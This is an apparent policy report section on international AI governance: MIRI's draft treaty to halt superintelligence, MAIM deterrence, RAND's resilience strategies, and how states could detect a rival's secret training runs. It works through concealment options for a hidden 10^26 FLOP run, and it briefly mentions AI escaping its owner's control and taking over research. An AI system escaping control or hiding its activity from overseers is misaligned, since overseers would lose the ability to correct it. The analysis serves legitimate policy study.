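Harack and colleagues report that states could verify many AI agreements today, but most of these are agreements to share knowledge, transfer chips or pool resources. They judge that states cannot yet verify the rules that matter most here, those on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. With the same effort, their rating for a system that detects and responds to AI emergencies goes from "no" to "maybe". Their rating for rules on AI-enabled weapons rises only from "very limited" to "limited", because armed forces would have to open some of their most secret equipment to inspectors.

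They reached these answers using deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers could train large models across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms would improve quickly. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, which a treaty might have to cover. A scheme that works under these assumptions should also work under easier conditions.

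The forecast is still uncertain, because it concerns equipment that nobody has installed at the necessary scale. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months. But they acknowledge many open questions about the cost and difficulty of deploying their networking scheme. New security features inside the chips would take several years to spread, and proving that they had no hidden purpose might be extremely difficult.

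### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's technical governance team, turn these ideas into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think superintelligence built with anything like today's methods could well cause human extinction. Their treaty would stop progress towards it until researchers can make it safe, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. This is far stricter than testing models before release and needs far more inspection.

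The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the level at which the 2023 US executive order required a report. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Since many of these models' weights are public, states cannot stop people from using them, but the draft bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. A developer needs permission for a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but not for a smaller one. Scher and colleagues describe the numbers as best guesses, and set them low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

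To keep developers from exceeding the limit in secret, the draft requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The table gives the authors' estimates of how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the banned level, and when officials should have registered them. The times assume a low-precision number format in which an H100 can do about 10^15 useful operations a second.

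| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

The largest clusters come first because they are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a site with about 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and official sales records may not show where those chips are. The timetable conflicts with the treaty text, which gives countries 120 days to gather even the smallest covered clusters into declared facilities.

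### Who declares and who inspects

Each member would give a new international technical body a register of its covered chips, with their locations and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Members would announce any transfer 14 days in advance. Broken chips would count as working until officials had supervised their destruction. The technical body would also monitor chip factories, so that new chips could not disappear before being registered.

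A developer seeking permission for a medium-sized training run would submit its code, its training data and a compute estimate. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors would continuously monitor what the declared clusters were doing, and owners would have to switch off any chips that the inspectors could not adequately check.

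The draft puts people inside the buildings because remote monitoring is not ready. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that sufficiently secure chip features would take two to five years to develop. They knew of no significant progress over the following year, so they still expected development to take that long.

Limits on training would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take only 10^24 in a little over four years. The draft therefore also bans or controls research into better general training methods and more efficient AI chips. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track their employment and place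 auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this seem possible. But they admit that a handful of people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would oversee the technical body. Both would have to agree to any new decision, and either could veto what the technical body decided. These rules would strongly protect each government against unfair treatment but also let it avoid scrutiny. A member that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval. Because approval would require consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical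 Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, instead lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council votes to stop it.

A veto would not entirely protect a member that cheats, because other governments would notice the refusal and draw their own conclusions. The draft requires the technical body to pass all its information to both the United States and China, which would each run their own verification effort. Members would also promise not to obstruct one another's monitoring, as the parties to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did.

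### What members may do to violators and outsiders

If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, order a country to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A member with credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence may take these actions without waiting for the council.

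The criticism that treaties lack serious penalties therefore does not apply to this one. Its final penalties are much like MAIM's maiming attacks, but they are subject to conditions. Except in an emergency, members must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and may not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. Other members agree in advance not to retaliate, and the council reviews the attack afterwards.

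These conditions might keep a limited strike from starting a war, but a government that has secretly broken the ban on superintelligence may also break its promise not to retaliate. The council would be little help in a dispute between its two members, since either could block a finding against itself. Enforcement between the United States and China would therefore depend on each country's willingness to act alone, as it does under MAIM. The agreement's advantage is that both countries would have better evidence and a written limit to judge it by.

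Countries that refuse to join would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. They could still rent monitored chips in member countries, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members might end this too. They would also face Protective Actions if they tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues justify these actions by arguing that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. But a country that has not joined has not agreed to inspections, so the coalition would have to rely on its own intelligence and on threats, which risks error.

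A member can leave after 12 months' notice, but it must first surrender its covered chips and chip-making equipment or let others disable them. The paper found little precedent for such demanding terms, and notes that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. A government determined to build superintelligence would probably keep its chips and expel the inspectors.

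### How much warning the agreement would give

On the table's assumptions, such a government could use 100,000 H100s to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 12 days and a 10^27 run in about four months. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would require, but other countries might have only weeks to agree on a response. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they chose to keep the chips and rely on inspection and enforcement. If states dismantled their chips and chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but the world would lose the benefits of AI already in use. As a further safeguard, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips.

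They accept that neither government was willing to sign such an agreement in 2025. They also list its drawbacks, including lost benefits from better AI, the end of the American lead and new powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They offer the agreement as a goal that countries could approach in stages, beginning with joint declarations and exchanges of information.

Delay would make the agreement harder to verify. The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, running existing models did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer. Scher and colleagues warn that once models can automate much of AI development, an agreement will also have to control how people use them. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this point is getting closer. Inspectors might then have to distinguish a model writing ordinary software from one designing its successor,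 when both run on the same chips and there is no large training run to detect. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how difficult this would be, and that it may become impossible as models improve.

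## The case for mutual restraint and resilience

Some researchers at RAND would let a rival's AI project continue rather than try to stop it with threats or inspections. They would keep watching the project and make their own country hard to cripple, whatever the project produces. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist, presents the fullest version of this strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He had earlier joined Rehman in arguing that MAIM's threats were hard to believe and dangerous to make.

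### The premise of gradual arrival

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps, and over a longer period than some of its advocates predict. AI might transform some industries while helping much less with biology or military strategy, where results depend on many interacting causes and on chance. Even where AI brings gains, people have to test its discoveries and manufacture the products, which can take years. On this view, a rival never faces a single moment when it must attack or accept domination.

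The dangers he does expect are smaller and more frequent. A terrorist group might use AI to design a pathogen, criminals might attack a power grid, or a model might cause unintended harm. Few of these would come from another great power, and destroying a Chinese data centre would do little to stop a terrorist who already had a capable model.

Leaders might still panic over a leap in AI that was never going to happen, but Mazarr sees little sign of this so far. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and most reports suggest Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller adds that China may be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then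 copy their work, which sabotage would destroy.

Forecasters disagree about the premise. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thought economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to absorb it. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at OpenAI, forecast that AI could do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney thought the years from 2022 to 2025 fitted the gradual pattern fairly well. METR's later findings at Anthropic point to acceleration, but not yet to a sudden leap.

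### The four elements of Resilient Equilibrium

First, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. He wants to add greater openness and cooperation against shared dangers, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. Each country would also have to avoid using its new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it means to subjugate the other. Mueller warns that foreign governments believe actions over words and are slow to revise a bad opinion. He thinks such arrangements work best when the benefits continue only as long as both sides behave.

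The pledge would need to define "attack". In a comment below Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM says that stealing a rival's model is arguably a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. If the pledge didn't cover theft, it would leave out one of the most likely hostile acts, but a ban on theft would be very hard to enforce.

The second element is better intelligence, which keeps unilateral monitoring but drops the threat of sabotage. Mazarr wants the United States to know as much as possible about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, so that it can notice misuse or loss of control, identify attackers, and see which abilities are improving fastest. Mistakes would do less harm than under MAIM, because a false alarm would lead a government to waste money on defences rather than sabotage a harmless project. But the spying itself may cause alarm,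 because a company that finds a foreign intruder in its network can't easily tell whether the intruder came to copy files or corrupt them.

Third, the United States would keep investing in AI, both by building better models and by putting AI to use throughout society, so that it never fell decisively behind. Mazarr thinks a country confident of its position has less reason to do something desperate. If China reasons the same way, both countries will keep developing AI as fast as they can, and Mueller cautions that racing hard may make it more difficult to reassure a rival.

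Resilience, the fourth element, is the centre of the strategy. For AI projects, Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing facilities, defending them against physical attacks and hacking, and duplicating what they contain. For society, he recommends much stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure, and practice in running essential services when some systems have failed. He also includes work on keeping AI under human control.

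Mazarr wants this resilience to preserve each country's ability to retaliate. During the Cold War, neither superpower could gain by striking first, because enough of the other's nuclear weapons would survive to destroy it. He argues that MAIM reverses this logic by making first strikes a normal tool of policy.

A country might also have a selfish reason to invest in resilience, even if its rival does nothing in return. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, measures success in AI by the gains minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A hypothetical country that gains 100 and loses 40 would therefore do worse than one that gains 80 and loses 10. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex, tightly connected technologies will sometimes fail however carefully people run them. He uses four scenarios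 to illustrate, though not prove, that even a modest advantage in handling such failures could grow over time.

The four elements sometimes conflict. If both countries hide their data centres, each will know less about the other's projects, and neither will easily reassure the other through openness. A government could reduce this problem by relying more on strong defences and spare capacity than on concealment.

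### What AGI Rideout recommends

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) starts from the danger that governments will take great risks in the race to AGI if they expect the first state to have it to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and find ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. If China used AI to control large swarms of drones, for instance, the United States would work on stopping the drones instead of targeting the laboratory that wrote the software. In nuclear strategy, a force that can "ride out" an attack survives it and can still retaliate, so its owner need not fire at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller hope that resilience will give leaders the same freedom to wait.

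With AGI Rideout, Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep as many options open as possible. The strategy is not a plan to win the race, and it does not limit the pace of AI. It is easier to adopt than a treaty because the United States can begin without China's agreement. But it offers little to people who fear that any superintelligence built with today's methods would escape control. American safety research cannot by itself make a Chinese project safe, and neither AGI Rideout nor Resilient Equilibrium would slow one down.

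An anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), describes two institutions that Frelinger and Mueller propose. A Strategic AI Response Agency would speed up work on countermeasures, and a National Intelligence Center for AI would watch foreign programmes. The reviewer sees a contradiction, because Frelinger and Mueller doubt that a state can tell when its rival is close to AGI but expect the new centre to spot dangerous military uses in time. Spotting military uses may be easier, at least for weapons that armies have to test and deploy in the open, though a new cyberweapon might be developed without such visible signs.

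### Hardening backed by massive retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney describe a more confrontational alternative, in which the United States would harden its AI projects, make it difficult for an enemy to learn how advanced they are, and commit in advance to massive retaliation for any attack on them. They call this risky and do not endorse it, but they think it isn't obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks clear red lines and an agreed escalation ladder.

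This strategy uses many of the same defences as Mazarr's, but for a different purpose. It keeps open the possibility of a decisive American victory, while Mazarr wants each country to feel sure that the other cannot win decisively.

| | MAIM | Resilient Equilibrium | Hardening and retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own data centres | Open to disruption by a rival | Dispersed and defended | Hardened and secret |
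| Rival's dangerous project | Sabotage it | Watch it and prepare for the results | Try to stay ahead of it |
| Message to the rival | A bid for dominance will fail | Neither side should attack the other's projects | Any attack will bring massive retaliation |

The threat of retaliation has to be severe to work. Mueller points out that a state losing the race might sacrifice its own AI industry to destroy the leader's, so the threat of a response in kind may not deter it. But a threat of massive retaliation for a few corrupted files is hard to believe, and the victim may not know whom to punish.

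Whether sabotage is worthwhile can depend on how likely the attacker thinks retaliation is. In the calculation given earlier, sabotage is worthwhile when p × s × L, the harm it can be expected to prevent, exceeds K, the attacker's own expected loss. The earlier figures for quiet interference were 25 for the harm prevented and 10 for the loss. Suppose that retaliation would add a loss of 400. If the attacker sees a 10 per cent chance that the victim will identify it and retaliate, its expected loss rises to 50 and sabotage is no longer worthwhile. If it sees only a 2 per cent chance, the expected loss is 18, which is still less than the harm prevented.

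### Whether data centres should stay vulnerable

MAIM fails if states can put their projects beyond their rivals' reach, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise against drastic hardening. The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that if developers stop needing large central sites, states might agree to keep their chips together anyway, so that each can still disable the other's projects. Mazarr, by contrast, recommends dispersing and protecting chips. Mueller writes that "one cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure."

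The same calculation shows why protection might deter an attack. If it cuts the chance of successful sabotage from 50 to 15 per cent, the left side falls from 25 to 7.5, which is below the cost of quiet interference even without a threat of retaliation. But Mueller notes that an attacker may try even when success is unlikely if the cost is low enough. At a cost of 2, for example, interference would still be worthwhile. Defenders also have to protect many points, because an attacker needs only one weak one. They pay most of the cost in advance, and the extra security may slow their own research.

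Staying vulnerable is difficult too. Mueller observes that the American AI industry is very large, has a lot of spare capacity, and belongs mostly to several private companies. The government would have to persuade these companies to stay vulnerable to a foreign state.

It is less clear how a rival would react to the defences. Mueller argues that most measures to protect AI projects add little offensive military power, so they need not make a rival feel less secure. A thicker wall or a second power supply does add little offensive power, but a government that expects the project behind the wall to produce decisive power will still see the wall as a threat. The promises not to attack that Mazarr proposes would matter most while the defences were being built, when a frightened government would also be most tempted to break them.

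### What happens if progress is sudden

Hendrycks and colleagues think an intelligence recursion could make AI improve ten times as fast. A six-month lead would then represent five years of progress at the earlier pace, and the follower might have no realistic way to catch up. If a defence took three months to build, the weapons it was meant to counter would advance by another two and a half years' worth of development in that time.

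Promises of restraint would also be harder to keep if the chance of disaster rose. If it went from 5 to 50 per cent, the expected benefit of sabotage would be 75, even with the chance of success at 15 per cent. That exceeds the downside of 50, which included the threat of retaliation. A frightened government would then have reason to attack a project that years of hardening had made difficult to stop. If the project's owner had lost control of the AI, the same defences might keep outsiders from shutting it down.

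Mazarr accepts that "a single, profound threshold" could change his assessment, but he argues that resilience would soften the shock, because a country that can survive an attack and retaliate has less reason to strike in panic. The political scientist James Fearon supports this argument in Kreps and colleagues' collection. He argues that even AGI could not reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, because the attacker could not test its plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably and disconnect critical systems from outside networks. In his view, the leader in AI would still be unable to invade its rival safely and would have limited power to coerce it.

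If Fearon is right, the follower could survive even a sudden leap. Hendrycks and colleagues think a superintelligence might find a way around such defences, and nobody can test either prediction now. Fearon's argument also does not apply to an AI that has escaped its owner's control, since nuclear weapons would not deter it the way they deter a government.

Defenders of resilience can also point out that turning software into military power takes time. A sudden improvement in AI would not instantly produce a fleet of drones or a missile shield. Cyberattacks are the main exception because they need no factory, so a country would have to strengthen its networks well before any such improvement. Frelinger and Mueller intend their measures to be useful however AI develops. *Analytical Evaluation Report* replies that a country might get through the transition and still become irrelevant later.

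A sudden leap could also undermine MAIM. If it cut the breakout time to a few weeks, a rival might act too late, and keeping data centres vulnerable would have achieved little. The commenter who defends MAIM expects a recursion to take months and to be visible enough for other states to disrupt. In that case vulnerability could be very valuable, and years spent hardening data centres would have removed a real chance to intervene.

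## What a state can learn about a rival's AI projects without its consent

Whether a government could interrupt an intelligence recursion depends partly on how much it can see from outside. The largest sites are hard to miss. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the biggest in November was the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, whose computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW). Colossus 2 in Tennessee had 946 MW. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW, roughly what the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

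It is much harder to learn what the owners are doing inside these buildings, or whether they have more chips somewhere else.

### Satellite and thermal images

Epoch AI identifies AI data centres and estimates their power use from commercial satellite images, public documents and company statements, so an intelligence agency should be able to do at least as well. Epoch's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free, low-resolution images show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. Epoch buys sharper images to count the fans. Its analysts use the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat the cooling system can remove, and from that how much power the chips use. Epoch believes that about 80 per cent of its power estimates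 are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but it has made larger mistakes. Its analysts misidentified the cooling equipment at Microsoft's Wisconsin site and got an estimate of 1,500 MW, far too much for a building of that size.

The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a data centre in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when builders began clearing the land. Epoch judged the first building operational in June 2025, partly because some of its fans had coloured smears in satellite images. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves a smear. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with about 170 MW of power and as much computing capacity as 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts that at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity.

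The chip figure for Horinger depends on information that photographs don't show, including the type of chip and a report that about 76 per cent of the racks in the area were occupied. Images can also miss AI chips, because Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of them without any obvious fans outside. Even when Epoch is sure of a site's size, it sometimes doesn't know which company is using it, because rental agreements are often secret.

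Thermal images can show that a building is in use. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes infrared as especially promising for finding concealed data centres, because their chips give off so much heat. But other industries also produce heat, and chips get hot whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions.

By December 2026 Epoch estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. The rest may be missing because Epoch concentrates on large, recent sites, mostly in the United States, and not because anyone has hidden it. But Epoch often learns about sites from announcements and news reports, and a government trying to hide a project would not announce it.

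### Power and construction records

American data center developers usually need an air quality permit for their backup generators, and the application often gives the number of generators, their capacity and sometimes the building plans. Many local governments put these documents online, where a foreign analyst can read them. For the Abilene data center, Epoch compared six estimates of each building's power, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

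Other countries publish less, but they do publish some information. In September 2026, a local government in Inner Mongolia announced that another building at Horinger had passed a completion step, and Epoch used the announcement to estimate when the building would open. Plans can also change after a developer files them.

A spy with access to an electricity grid's data could look for large unexplained loads. This works less well for small sites, and the largest may soon not use the grid at all. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that the largest proposals are for multi-gigawatt campuses with their own off-grid power supply. Such a campus would not appear in the grid's data, but its generating equipment would be easy to see from above.

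Power data is also a poor guide to what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify a data centre's work from its power use if a determined state were trying to disguise it.

### Chip purchases

Analysts can estimate an upper limit on a country's computing capacity by finding the scarcest part in its chip supply. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, expected the Chinese manufacturer SMIC's capacity to stop limiting production of Huawei's Ascend AI chips by the end of 2025. The scarcest part then becomes high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as it could get domestically in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

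A ceiling of this kind helps a state judge whether a rival has secretly built an industry as large as its own. It is much less useful for finding a single project, which might need only a small share of the rival's chips.

National totals also don't show who has the chips or what they are for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs something like banks' "Know Your Customer" checks to learn how China uses its computing capacity. Chip registers would also help, but only if somebody keeps them honestly.

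### Human sources, intercepts and cyber espionage

People inside a project can explain its purpose. In September 2026, TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre under construction in Inner Mongolia. People familiar with the plan said the chips were for inference, which means running finished models to answer users, and that DeepSeek had no current plans to train on them. Satellites could not have established the chips' intended use. But DeepSeek could change its intentions once the chips were in place.

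Detailed inside information still needs checking. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, discusses Huawei's systems and his own company's computing infrastructure. The newsletter compared his claims with technical papers, supply-chain data and industry reporting to see whether they were plausible. An intelligence agency would have to do much the same, and also consider whether someone had leaked the transcript to mislead it.

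*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that human sources will become more important. According to the article, AI will make technical spying cheap and widely available, but will also flood the world with disinformation and noise. AI may also help counter-intelligence services predict where a foreign officer will meet a source, which may make human sources harder to run.

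Intercepted messages can reveal orders, schedules and arguments among staff. Encryption hides the content of most messages, but an eavesdropper may still learn which sites exchange large amounts of data, and when. A careful project would keep its most sensitive discussions off the network.

An intruder in a developer's network might see far more, including code, test results and records of training runs. Of all the methods here, network intrusion and a well-placed human source are the most likely to show that AI systems have taken over the research. American projects appear vulnerable to intrusion. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found outsiders could steal or watch the models in today's top data centres, and that the same was probably true of the most advanced sites under construction.

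Access of this kind can end without warning, and an owner who discovers the intruder can plant false files. Even a state that knows exactly what a rival laboratory has built could misjudge how it will affect the balance of power. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, expects China to follow American technical work closely, but points out that tracking a technology is far easier than predicting the effects of something unprecedented.

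### An illustrative secret project

Suppose a government wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in secret, using 100,000 chips. The figures are illustrative. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second and finishes in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, it draws about 140 MW.

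A project of this size is conspicuous if it is built in one place. Uptime Intelligence has identified just over 350 publicly announced campuses above 100 MW since early 2021, few enough for analysts to examine every site of this size individually. Less efficient chips make the project more conspicuous because they use more power. At the ratio Epoch estimates for Horinger, the same capacity would need about 210 MW for the computing hardware alone.

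If the government spreads the chips over 20 sites, each site has 5,000 chips and draws 7 MW, far below the 100 MW at which Epoch generally begins tracking American data centres. Scher and colleagues thought intelligence agencies could probably find 10,000 H100s but were themselves unsure about 1,000, so it is unclear whether agencies would find a site of this size. The government could also hide the sites among many ordinary facilities. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 633 large and very large data centres in China in 2023.

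Spreading a run across 20 sites gives the other side more chances to find something but makes each discovery less valuable. If it has a 10 per cent chance of identifying each site, independently of the others, its chance of identifying at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. On average it will find two, and its chance of finding ten or more is below 1 in 100,000. If it disables two sites, the other 18 can finish the run in 32 days instead of 29.

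This calculation assumes that each site's chance of being found is independent of the others', which favors the side that is hiding them. Twenty sites need more staff, leases and deliveries than one, and a single person with the full list could expose them all.

The government could also put the project inside a publicly known data centre. Colossus 2 has the computing capacity of more than a million H100s, according to Epoch, so the whole run would occupy less than a tenth of it for a month. The site would look the same from above.

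| | One dedicated site | Twenty small sites | Part of a giant site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 5,000 at each | 100,000 among more than a million |
| Power | 140 MW | 7 MW at each | 140 MW out of about 1,000 or more |
| View from a satellite | A large new AI data centre | Small data centres among hundreds of others | A familiar data centre |
| Most likely source of discovery | Images and construction records | An insider or unusual data traffic | An insider or an intruder in the network |

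The last arrangement is the simplest for a country that already has giant data centres, and it requires no new training methods. Dispersal matters more if inspectors or foreign hackers can see inside the large sites.

### How far distributed training has come

Splitting a project across twenty sites can hide it only if the sites can train one model together. Usually, each site trains a copy of the model, and the copies combine their corrections after every step. For a model with a trillion weights, this means moving about two terabytes each time. If each step took ten seconds, every site would need a connection of about 1,600 gigabits a second. If each site instead trained its copy for an hour before combining, it would need only about 4.5 gigabits a second, which an ordinary leased fibre line can carry. But the copies would diverge during that hour, so the model may learn less from the same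 amount of computation.

Google DeepMind published a method of this kind, DiLoCo, in 2023. The following year, the start-up Prime Intellect used it to train a model with 10 billion weights on chips spread across three continents. That run took roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute for the secret project above. Google trained its large Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, but over its own very fast network.

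China has since made more ambitious claims. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by an infrastructure company, says that a network connecting 40 Chinese cities began operating in December 2025 and works at 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre. Even if accurate, that figure doesn't show that anybody has trained a leading model over the network. It is still uncertain whether 20 small sites could complete a 10^26 FLOP run at a reasonable cost.

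Developers have kept building larger single sites. Epoch finds that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which suggests that concentration is still the better choice for a company with nothing to hide. Scher and Thiergart warn against relying on this pattern, because a state that breaks an agreement would have a reason to disperse that commercial developers don't have. Such a state might accept a considerable loss of computation. If dispersal wasted a quarter of it, the run would take 39 days instead of 29.

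### Arnold's observability problem

Political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM depends on each country seeing its rival's progress more clearly than either is likely to. Each could miss a real advance or mistake ordinary activity for a bid for dominance.

He mainly objects that chips, computing capacity and data centres are unreliable measures of progress. New algorithms, new model designs and better use of data may matter as much, and none of them is visible from above. His example is DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, which DeepSeek had developed at much lower cost than leading American models. It surprised senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations.

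The small scale of the hardware supports him. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 Nvidia chips. At the rate used above, these would draw about 3 MW, less than half the power of one of the 20 small sites. But DeepSeek had published a detailed technical report on V3 the month before, so surprised officials had overlooked public information. R1 was also an efficient way to catch up with the leaders, and it gave China no decisive advantage. The episode shows that a small cluster can produce an important model and that governments can fail to notice, but it is weaker evidence that a state could secretly overtake everyone else with so little hardware.

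In Arnold's example of a false alarm, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud service, and Washington mistakes this for a race to superintelligence. DeepSeek's order for Inner Mongolia would be easy to misread in this way. Even the explanation that the chips are for inference would not entirely reassure an American analyst, because an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of copies of a model work as AI researchers, also consists largely of inference. The analyst would have to know whether the copies were serving cloud customers or doing AI research.

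In Kreps and colleagues' collection, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. An outsider can tell them apart only by looking deep into a state's military and economic secrets. This makes both treaty verification and spying harder, though a treaty can at least oblige the owner to help.

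Arnold adds that intelligence agencies would have to follow many laboratories, some with several sites. He counts at least a dozen developing frontier models in the United States and several in allied European countries. Monitoring is probably easier for China than for the United States, because security at Western laboratories is lax and Chinese developers work closely with a government that has few limits on domestic surveillance. But leading Chinese companies publish many of their models, so American analysts can study them directly.

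He also doubts that agencies could keep up with a sudden breakthrough. If superintelligence arrived within days of the first sign, even an accurate report would come too late. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to reach superintelligence. Delaney notes, however, that if progress is slow enough for everyone to follow comfortably, the leader may never gain a decisive advantage, and there is less reason for sabotage. MAIM works best when the speed of progress is between these two.

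### Whether this is a problem for deterrence alone

Hendrycks and Khoja give Arnold the same answer they give their other critics, that the danger comes from the race rather than from MAIM. They add that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They argue that MAIM gives states reasons to keep projects visible, through talks, transparency and eventually verification.

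The political scientist Sarah Kreps gives this reply some independent support. She argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states do not know how close their rivals are to AGI. Her explanation of that danger does not depend on any policy of sabotage, and she thinks governments have other ways to manage it.

The reply convincingly answers the charge that MAIM creates the uncertainty, but it does not show that MAIM can work despite it. A government that follows Mazarr's strategy of resilience can prepare for a range of threats without knowing which project is the most dangerous, whereas one that threatens sabotage has to find the right project in time, and its rival has to believe that it will. The calculation at the start of this report assumed an 80 per cent chance of detecting a project, a 50 per cent chance that the government would then act, and a 50 per cent chance that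 the sabotage would work, which gave a 20 per cent chance of stopping the project. If concealment cuts the chance of detection to 10 per cent, the chance of stopping the project falls to 2.5 per cent.

The threat of sabotage may also make rivals harder to watch. Arnold expects a state that fears sabotage to hide its progress and spread false information about it. States already have commercial and military reasons for secrecy, so nobody can say how much the threat would add, but any added secrecy would weaken the monitoring that MAIM depends on.

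### Security against visibility

An agency that breaks into a rival's laboratory only to monitor its training records may also be able to copy its model. Arnold therefore expects spying to increase tension, because each side could use it to speed up its own project.

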